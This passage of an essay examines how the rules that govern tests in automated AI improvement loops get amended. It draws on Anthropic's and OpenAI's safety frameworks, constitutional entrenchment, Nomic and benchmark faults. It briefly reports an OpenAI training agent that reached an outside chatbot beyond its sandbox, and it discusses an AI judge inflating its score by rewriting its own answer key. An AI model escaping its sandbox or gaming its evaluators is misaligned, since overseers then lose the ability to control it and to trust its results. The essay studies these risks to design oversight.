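Timing makes another amendment hard to judge. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argues that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly don't depend on such theft. That reasoning could apply to any model, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have made the change without a release approaching.

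The biggest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Earlier versions had promised adequate safeguards whatever competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Critics can fairly call this a weaker commitment. Anthropic replies that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes an added check, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on comparing the model's risk with existing risk.

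Anthropic had released four more versions by 8 July. Two of them dealt with the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which is the threshold most relevant to improvement loops. Version 3.1 defined "doubling the rate of progress" as doubling overall progress in AI, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed steady, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Both changes rule out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has been hard to define.

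Some amendments loosened the policy, but version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The change clause also has a loophole. The Responsible Scaling Officer both proposes amendments and decides what the current text means, and an interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment without going to the board.

### OpenAI's framework and the model that reached its top threshold

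OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under the second version (OpenAI, 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates to the framework. The group also advises on the safeguards for each model. Company leaders accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause sets some of the conditions for loosening safeguards before anyone knows which model the change will apply to.

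The second version also did not specify the safeguards for models at its highest level, called Critical, and said that development should halt until OpenAI had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI paused its largest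 planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

The rewrite therefore began when the company already knew which model the rule was about to apply to. But at least one of the accompanying changes burdened OpenAI itself. Constantin reports that new monitoring became compulsory for the most capable training runs and added about 20% to their computing costs. An amendment is less suspicious when it burdens the organisation proposing it, even if a result prompted the change.

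Critics have also questioned whether enough people remain to do the checking. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. In 2025, after reports that the company had cut the time for safety reviews, its head of preparedness told reporters that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

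A separate approver does sometimes say no. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had asked for more information many other times.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets reviews for three stages of a model's life: research, staff use and public release. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and Kolter's committee oversees them.

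Fixed stages prevent anyone from skipping a review, but the review's requirements can still change. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It offered only initial guidelines for these documents, and OpenAI expected the guidelines to change as it learned more.

### A faulty grader in round 140

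Suppose the invoice company plans 300 rounds with one candidate in each. Just after round 140, an engineer notices that the program recorded the 12.00 on a development invoice as 1,200, and that the script marked it right. The script removes commas and points before comparing amounts, so both figures become 1200.

The engineer freezes promotions and files a request. In it, the engineer describes the fault, proposes that the script compare amounts as numbers, and discloses having seen the development results and the past promotion decisions. The freeze helps the incumbent only until the company decides on the request.

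The next step is to classify the request. The written specification requires the program to record the correct amount, so the script departs from it and the request counts as a correction. If the specification had allowed approximate amounts, the same edit would have been a redefinition and would have gone to the full board.

The head of accounts, who uses the program's records and has no stake in its score, decides on the request. The evidence is the specification, the edited code and a trial on 100 development answers that two clerks have marked by hand. Half the answers are wrong and half are right, because a repaired script might start rejecting good answers. The head of accounts approves the fix on its merits, without yet knowing which versions would gain or lose.

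Before anyone sees those effects, the company also writes down how it will treat past promotions. It will look for the first promotion that the corrected script would have refused. The current version stays if it beats the version before that promotion by at least five invoices. Otherwise, the loop goes back to the earlier version.

A colleague from outside the project runs both scripts on the held-out answers only after this is done. The loop has promoted eight versions and kept all their answers, so the colleague can rescore 1,800 answers, including those of the original program, without running any version again. Nakajima built a loop that keeps this kind of record. Its log cannot be edited afterwards and includes every diagnosis, proposed repair, test result and decision. It also stores the model's responses, so an auditor can replay a run without paying for new responses.

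The first three promotions still pass. The other five look like this:

| Promoted in round | Old script | Corrected script | Change under corrected script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 161 | 160 | +5 |
| 58 | 168 | 158 | −2 |
| 83 | 173 | 163 | +5 |
| 109 | 178 | 168 | +5 |
| 131 (current version) | 183 | 173 | +5 |

The edit in round 58 misplaced decimal points, and the old script rewarded it. The company nevertheless keeps the current version because it gets 173 right, compared with 160 for the version from round 37. The company marks the promotion in round 58 as unsupported but leaves it in the log.

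The bad edit also stays in the program for now, because removing it would probably gain about two invoices, too few to meet the promotion rule. But the corrected script now marks misplaced decimals as errors on the development invoices as well, which gives the proposer a reason to fix them.

The old script may also have rejected good candidates, so the colleague rescores all 132 and finds two that would have passed. Each was an edit to an older version of the program, so the company applies both edits to the current version and submits them in ordinary rounds. It counts the rescoring as another use of the held-out set, because it used held-out results to choose which candidates to resubmit.

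Version 1.1 of the script takes effect in round 141. The progress chart shows the break and restarts at 173, without converting the old scores. An automatic check confirms that the loop is running the approved file. If version 1.1 fails, the company will freeze promotions again instead of rolling back to version 1.0, because that version is known to be wrong.

### Deciding faster than a board can meet

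Autoresearch runs 12 experiments an hour, so a board that met weekly would miss about 2,000 between meetings. Critics of change control argue that such a board would either delay the loop or approve whatever had already happened.

The board rules only on amendments, so it makes far fewer decisions than the number of experiments suggests. The invoice company needed one decision in 140 rounds. But a freeze would still hold up work, since autoresearch would lose 96 experiments during an eight-hour wait for the office to open.

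A loop could freeze its own promotions as soon as a check fails, and people could take longer to decide whether to resume. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Autoresearch could run about 30 experiments in that time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect internet access.

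For the amendments themselves, the usual reply is to approve some classes of change in advance. The invoice company might use four:

| Change | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement | 200 new invoices drawn at random when the replacement formula requires them | Software |
| Clear error in the answer key | Two clerks, who have not seen any program's answer, read the same amount | The clerks |
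| Fault in the scoring code | The misplaced decimal points | One named approver outside the project, the same day |
| New meaning or new promotion rule | Including late fees in the amount due | The full board |

The Red Queen system, which replaces its evaluators without a human vote, already works like the first row.

Advance approval fails most easily when changes are classified. If it takes a day to approve a scoring-code fix and ten minutes to approve a typo correction, people will describe more changes as typo corrections. People can also misclassify a change by honest mistake. Anthropic's staff thought they were choosing a better autonomy test, and only the later review found that the policy might have required an amendment.

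Small corrections also add up, especially if they all come from invoices that the incumbent failed. The company could require the clerks to check one randomly chosen passed invoice for each reported failure, and could send the whole batch to the board once corrections exceed a set number. The FDA's request for an assessment of combined effects addresses a similar risk.

Some faults fit no class, and these may be the most serious ones. Under OpenAI's second framework, the default in such cases was to halt until the company had written the missing standard. An automated improvement loop could do the same. But a long halt is expensive, which adds to the pressure to put an unfamiliar fault in a class that is handled faster.

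Agents can also file requests much faster than people can read them. If an agent submits 50 in a night, an approver who spends ten minutes on each needs more than eight hours. A limit would force the agent to choose the most important requests, but it might then leave out test faults that help it.

The list of classes is the most valuable thing to change. If the board agrees once to move scoring-code faults into the first row, software will decide every later fault of that kind without the board seeing it.

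## The case for entrenching the rules of amendment

Anyone who can change the amendment rule can also change whatever that rule protects. Suppose four of the company's five board members must approve any change to what the invoice test measures, but a simple majority can change the board's procedures. Three members want to drop handwritten invoices from the test. They can vote, three to two, to lower the requirement from four votes to three, and then drop the invoices without breaking any rule.

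*How to Amend a Constitution* (Abramowitz and Talmon, 2021) describes the same weakness in constitutions. If a simple majority can amend the decision rule, three-fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds requirement to three-fifths and then pass their proposal. Something similar happened in Hungary in 2010. The constitution required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution, but two-thirds could amend that requirement. The governing party, which held just over two-thirds of the seats, removed the four-fifths clause and adopted a new constitution the next year.

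Supporters of entrenchment conclude that the amendment rule needs stronger protection than the tests. A four-vote requirement offers little protection unless changing it also takes at least four votes. The tests can still change often. Supporters want to lock only a short list of rules about who approves each class of change, who sits on the board, and who decides which class a request belongs to.

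Economic theory gives some support for giving amendments their own voting rule. The economists Salvador Barbera and Matthew Jackson call a constitution self-stable if its society would not vote, by the constitution's own rules, to change it. They show that for many societies, no constitution that uses the same voting rule for amendments and ordinary business is self-stable, and they call using a single rule "dangerously simplistic".

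### Constitutional devices and their equivalents in a loop

Article V of the US Constitution requires more than one body to approve an amendment. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose one, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. In an automated improvement loop, a change to the amendment rule could require approval from four of the five board members and from the accounts department, which uses the program's records.

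Requiring more approvals helps entrench a rule only if the approvers want different things. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) measures a constitution's rigidity by its core, the outcomes that nobody can change given the amendment rules and the preferences of those who must agree. Adding a body that always agrees with the existing ones does not enlarge the core. Two managers may answer to the same director, which would make them less independent than US senators and state legislators, who answer to different voters, and three copies of one AI model would be less independent still.

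Another device is delay. The 27th Amendment, proposed in 1789 and ratified in 1992, prevents a change in congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election. In Greece, Tsebelis explains, a new electoral law applies to the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it, and otherwise from the election after that. In France, by contrast, ordinary laws set the electoral system, and parliament switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986. Norway applies a delay to its whole constitution. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that members propose an amendment after one general election but can vote on it only after the next.

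In an improvement loop, the equivalent of the 27th Amendment is a rule that a changed test never applies to the candidate that prompted the change. If candidate 88 fails because the script rejects "1.200,00", its engineer can ask for a repair, but the failure stands and the repaired script applies only to later candidates.

An election can replace the politicians who voted for a pay rise, but the next candidate in an improvement loop may be almost identical to the last. The engineer could add a blank line to candidate 88 and submit it as candidate 89, so the rule has to cover the underlying edit as well as the candidate. The company could refuse to retest that edit until it has drawn new held-out invoices. This would not have blocked the two rejected edits that the company resubmitted after repairing its faulty grader, because neither had prompted the repair.

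Some constitutions put a few principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or basic principles such as human dignity and democracy. Its drafters remembered that a two-thirds vote in 1933 had given Hitler the power to make laws without parliament. The equivalent in an automated improvement loop would be a rule that the proposer can never edit the scoring files or erase the record of past decisions. Software can enforce this more strictly than law can because the operating system blocks the edit, although the administrator who set the permissions can still change them.

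In India, judges limit the amending power. The Supreme Court held in 1973, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. Parliament responded in 1976 by amending the amendment clause to say that its power had no limits. The court struck that change down in 1980, reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one. Law & Liberty's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* mentions courts from Bangladesh to Peru that have claimed or used a similar power over amendments.

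An invoice company could give an outside reviewer the power to cancel an amendment that followed every procedure but defeated the purpose of the test. Suppose the board drops handwritten invoices from the test, then photographed ones, then those in foreign currencies, each by a proper vote. The reviewer could cancel the third change because the three together defeat the test's purpose. The drawback is that the decision would depend heavily on the reviewer's judgment, since nobody has defined the test's basic structure in advance.

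A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date. Thomas Jefferson wanted whole constitutions to expire frequently because he "thought the dead should not rule the living", as Zachary Elkins put it in the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007). A company could let its amendment rule expire after 300 rounds unless the approvers renew it. If the loop then stops promoting candidates until the approvers decide, everyone has a reason to settle the matter, but if it carries on without the rule, anyone who dislikes the rule can just wait for it to expire.

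Many constitutions make some provisions harder to amend than others. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour making most provisions fairly easy to change and a few harder. The invoice company's four classes of change already work this way for the tests. Entrenchment adds a fifth class, for changes to the list of classes and to the approvers.

All of these devices work better in a country than in an automated improvement loop, because people whom a bad amendment would harm can vote, protest or go to court. Suppliers who write their invoices by hand probably don't know that the test exists, so they are unlikely to object if handwritten invoices are removed from it. The company therefore has to appoint someone to represent them, and its reviewer has to examine every amendment without waiting for a complaint.

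### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

If the amendment rule is the highest rule, the only authority for changing it is the rule itself. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, argued in 1969 that this leads to a contradiction. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument as a deduction. For the invoice company's board, it would look like this:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least four members approve it.
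2. At least four members have approved a new rule to replace line 1.
3. Therefore, the new rule is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if at least three members approve it.

An amendment with exactly three votes is invalid under line 1 but valid under line 3. The conclusion contradicts a premise, so the deduction fails. Ross therefore concluded that the old rule cannot authorise the new one.

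One reply is that the two rules are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the deduction still needs both, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one. His solution was an unwritten higher rule that nobody can amend, which requires people to obey the current amending authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

The philosopher Peter Suber accepts that there is a contradiction but thinks the law can function despite it. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) points out that 47 of the 50 US states have used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses. No court has struck down such a change. Suber concludes that a rule is law because a country's people and officials accept it as law, whether or not it follows logically from earlier rules.

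*Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) argues that self-reference in legal change really expresses the passage of time, which basic logic cannot represent. Software can represent the passage of time with version numbers. If version 1.0 of the board's rules decides whether version 1.1 takes effect in round 141, no program has to apply both versions at once.

Suber's answer is awkward for supporters of entrenchment. Suber argues that if rules depend on acceptance, a clause declaring that it can never change fails because it lasts only as long as people accept it. Such a clause can still slow people down and make a violation obvious.

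A company still has to decide which of two kinds of power, distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, its board should have. A body with *continuing* power can change anything except that power, while a body with *self-embracing* power can also give its power away for good. A board with self-embracing power could vote to let the loop approve all future amendments permanently. Supporters of entrenchment would deny the board that option. The danger is greater with software than with law, because people can stop accepting a law, but a company that gives a loop sole control of the passwords may be unable to regain control.

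### Four turns of Nomic

Suber invented *Nomic*, a game in which a player proposes a rule change on each turn. It starts with 16 rules called immutable and 13 called mutable. Players can change even an immutable rule, but they first have to vote unanimously to make it mutable. An immutable rule takes precedence over any mutable rule that conflicts with it, so players can't get around it by passing a mutable rule that contradicts it.

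Imagine five players, Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli, who take turns in that order. They play by computer, where the rules allow players to plan together, and the first three have formed an alliance. Every change needs a unanimous vote for the first two rounds. After that, unless the players have amended Rule 203, it automatically lowers the requirement to a simple majority. The third round then begins:

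1. Ana proposes that Ana should settle all disputes about the rules. The rule on judges is mutable, and the allies win by three votes to two.
2. Ben proposes to amend Rule 207, which gives each player exactly one vote, so that Dev and Eli have none. It is mutable too, and the allies win again.
3. Cara proposes to make Rule 109 mutable. This is the rule that requires a unanimous vote to unlock an immutable rule. All three remaining votes are in favour. Dev objects that an immutable rule makes every player an eligible voter, so the vote was not unanimous. Ana rules that a player with no votes cannot vote against anything.
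4. Dev and Eli take their turns but can't pass anything. Ana then proposes to repeal Rule 109, and the allies agree. A simple majority can now unlock every rule in the game.

The third step depended on a generous ruling, and a neutral judge might have stopped it. Otherwise, the allies followed the rules in force at each step. The unanimity requirement failed because it depended on the rules for how many votes each player has and who settles disputes, and neither rule was protected. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it entrenched the four-vote requirement but let the managing director replace board members and classify requests.

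### How long constitutions last, and whether rigid rules work

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) studied 792 constitutional systems from independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19% reach age 50.

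Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer. Elkins and colleagues measured ease of amendment by estimating how much each country's formal procedure affected its chance of passing an amendment, after allowing for other influences such as wars and coups. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. The Local reports that only 14 of 900 national constitutions have reached age 100, and that Ginsburg and Melton credit the survival of Norway's largely to its flexibility.

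A constitution can survive while the limits inside it disappear, so this evidence against entrenchment is weaker than it looks. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for office again. Elkins and colleagues count those constitutions as survivors. In Peru and Venezuela, where opposition in the legislature blocked normal amendments, Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez replaced the whole constitution and extended the presidential term. Flexibility preserved the first three constitutions but not their limits on re-election. Similarly, an amendment rule that stays in force for a whole run may simply have been easy for the owner to change.

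Mexico kept both its 1917 constitution and its one-term limit for presidents, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the constitution's legitimacy. In their theory, a written limit works because it gives people a shared definition of a violation, so those who would be afraid to resist alone can resist together. But few people watch an AI improvement loop, and most of them may work for its owner. Publishing the amendment rule and the record of changes would at least let outsiders notice a violation.

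Researchers also disagree about whether difficult procedures reduce the number of amendments. Ginsburg and Melton studied 790 constitutions for *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found that the formal rules had no statistically significant effect in their models. The rules predicted change less well than "amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

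Tsebelis objects that past amendment rates are a poor measure of culture and that including them can hide the effect of the rules. The United States' score, oddly, depends on the Articles of Confederation, which, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes, were never amended. Tsebelis also argues that constitutions may be irrelevant in non-democracies, and that studies should give more weight to important amendments than to trivial ones. With those changes and a new measure of rigidity, Tsebelis found that rigid rules did reduce significant amendments in 94 democracies, while flexible rules made them possible but did not guarantee them.

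Other studies are divided as well. *Social capital institutional rules and constitutional amendment rates* lists six that found fewer amendments under rigid rules and four that found no effect. This is partly because researchers measure rigidity in different ways, and their rankings of countries often disagree. Formal barriers probably hold back major amendments in working democracies, but habits matter too. If a company's engineers quietly edited the tests during the last run, a stricter rule may not stop them from doing it again.

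Rigid rules are weakest against leaders who already control the approvers. Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, examines how such leaders amend and replace constitutions to weaken democracy, in countries including Venezuela and Hungary. He concludes that the usual protections are either hard to use against them or easy to avoid. This is a legal argument from selected cases, so it does not show how often the protections fail. But it suggests that the invoice company should worry about who appoints its board at least as much as about how many votes an amendment needs.

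### What may revise the anchor

Entrenchment also has to cover the anchor, which is used to decide whether a new evaluator may replace the old one. The company's staff may have made mistakes in grading the 100 letters. Someone could check those grades against a better set, but that set would need checking too, and so on without end.

Letting the evaluators correct the anchor would avoid the regress, and a good AI judge may well spot a letter that a tired clerk misgraded. But the judge could raise its score without judging any better. If it agrees with the staff on 80 of 100 letters and is allowed to "correct" ten of the other 20, its score rises to 90. It would also miss any mistake it shares with the staff, because it would see no disagreement to correct.

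Another way is to declare the anchor final. That ends the regress, but it makes every error in the anchor permanent.

On this view, people must have the final say, although they also make mistakes. Whether the letters are good depends partly on what the company and its customers want, so no answer key has more authority than their judgment. In Suber's account of law, the chain of rules also ends with people, who accept some of the rules as binding. A test can't accept or reject the rule that governs it. This answer is weaker where people disagree widely, as the raters of emotional support did.

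The regress is also shorter in practice than in theory. People already decide on amendments far less often than the loop tests candidates, and the company might not change its amendment rule at all during a run.

The company could treat suspected errors in the anchor like those in the answer key. Software would report them, and two clerks would regrade the letters blind. Any correction would apply from the next choice of evaluator, so reporting an error would not help the judge that reported it in the current one.

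### When the locked rule is wrong

People who entrench a rule may be wrong about what deserves protection. Article V of the US Constitution originally barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. In 1861, two-thirds of both houses of Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, but if enough had, the abolition of slavery would have started with a dispute about whether the Constitution allowed it.

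A loop's owners could make a similar but less serious mistake by locking the rule that every invoice in the test must have a single correct amount. If customers then start sending invoices that show the same total in two currencies, the test has to leave those invoices out or mark some good answers wrong.

A rule that people may lawfully change can still become locked in practice. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* describes how political stalemate can make an amendment impossible although the text allows it. If changing the company's amendment rule requires the board and the accounts department to agree, and they have stopped cooperating, the rule is as fixed as if nobody had the power to change it.

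People then look for a way around the rule, and may reinterpret it. Elkins and colleagues note that pressure on judges to do this may grow when formal amendment is hard. In a company, the same pressure would fall on whoever interprets the text, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

The loop's engineers may also start again under new rules. Replacing a constitution usually takes a political crisis, but an engineer can copy a loop, write a new amendment rule and restart it in an afternoon. Entrenchment therefore works only if somebody outside the loop cares which rules it ran under. For example, a customer could refuse a program unless every version came from a loop with the published amendment rule.

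Supporters reply that owners should lock procedures and leave the content of the tests open. A rule about who approves a new definition of "amount due" is less likely to become outdated than the definition itself. Owners can also make it easier to stop the loop than to loosen its rules. One clerk could halt promotions on finding a serious fault, while changing who may approve amendments would still require a delay and approval from the board and the accounts department. The stricter requirement reflects the greater risk, since a mistaken change to the approvers could affect every later decision, while a mistaken halt would lose the company some time.

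## Do fixed tests stop measuring progress?

A test that never changes will probably fail if people use it for long enough. For the owner of a loop, the question is whether it fails before a changeable test would be gamed. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies found little overfitting, which favours freezing the test, but a test can also fail for four other reasons:

- Saturation: the best systems score so close together that the test can't show which is better, as when the invoice program reaches 196 out of 200.
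- Leakage: the test's answers get into the training data of the underlying language model. If the company had posted its 200 invoices online, a newer model might know the amounts without reading the page.
- Errors in the items: the answer key or the scoring code rejects good work or accepts bad work.
- Changed purpose: the test measures what it always did, but the owner now needs something else, such as fraud detection.

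Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, correcting the script doesn't help if a test is too easy. The best records of all four causes come from public benchmarks, which thousands of people use and some audit.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. It calls a benchmark stagnant when the top models' scores are bunched together at a low level, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

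Their measure starts with the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divides it by the gap's standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would produce):

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation score equals 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. The researchers count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

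The count of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to calculate standard errors with √n instead of the usual n, the number of test items. They did this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not look unsaturated merely because of their size. A benchmark with 500 items is therefore treated as if it had about 22. If its best model scores 90% and its fifth best 85%, S is 0.77, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used all 500 items, S would be 0.003, and an ordinary significance test would find a significant difference between the two models.

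When the researchers replaced √n with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, which is consistent with the formulas for rationed tests.

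Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, so Akhtar and colleagues treat this result cautiously. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one example of a durable benchmark. Expert authorship may protect a benchmark only temporarily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

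The researchers also conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a large benefit. Secrecy should still have little effect, because it protects a test against leakage, but a model that really improves will reach the top of a secret test too.

### SWE-bench and its two replacements

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix code in response to real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what happened next.

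Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. The industry adopted this cleaned set, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure. By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

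OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common fault was a test that required an unstated detail. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One bug report describes one fault in a number-theory function, but the tests cover three.

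OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for a model, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. If no fair solution could pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the leading score was already close to that at 80.9%.

The answers had leaked too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each task, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced some fixes or task details. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave details of the bug report and the official fix.

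Leakage and faulty items made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not explicitly ask for, but the parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning as part of a later release of the software. A model can score higher on unfair tasks like this if it has already seen the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

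The second audit instead chose its tasks with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
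| Tasks reviewed | 138 of 500 | 286 of 731 |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Faulty share of all tasks | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The replacement therefore had a larger known share of faulty tasks than the test it replaced. The difference may partly come from how the faults were found, because the filter could flag any task, while the first audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with.

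Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but if the engineers were right, only 482 were sound. It must then have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' lower count. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A model may also have guessed some of the hidden requirements. The faults in SWE-bench Pro could therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and a high score did not mean that the model had completed that share of the work.

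### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath seemed well protected against such problems. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Its questions were new and unpublished, and a program could check the answers. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one question in 20.

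A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated how many problems were too hard for the models then available. Between them, models had solved 57% of the private problems in the three lower tiers at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that more attempts would raise this to 70% at most. It allowed 10% for faulty problems, more than its launch estimate of 7%, and concluded that about 20% were out of reach.

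That allowance was much too small. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI had found more errors than expected in its own testing. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians checked.

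Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) needed correction or removal. Some of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 probably contained errors. Early reviewers may have missed these errors because finding a subtle mistake in a research-level problem can require solving it. By 2026, AI models could solve many of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which several models correctly answered a public problem as stated, but the statement contained an error.

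Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the models' rankings on version 2 were similar but their scores were higher across the board. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

The correction could explain almost all of GPT-5.5's rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the model scored about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different dates and partly from secondary leaderboards. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version. If the model had failed all seven of the problems that were removed, it would have 17 of the remaining 41. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and then solved them, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%.

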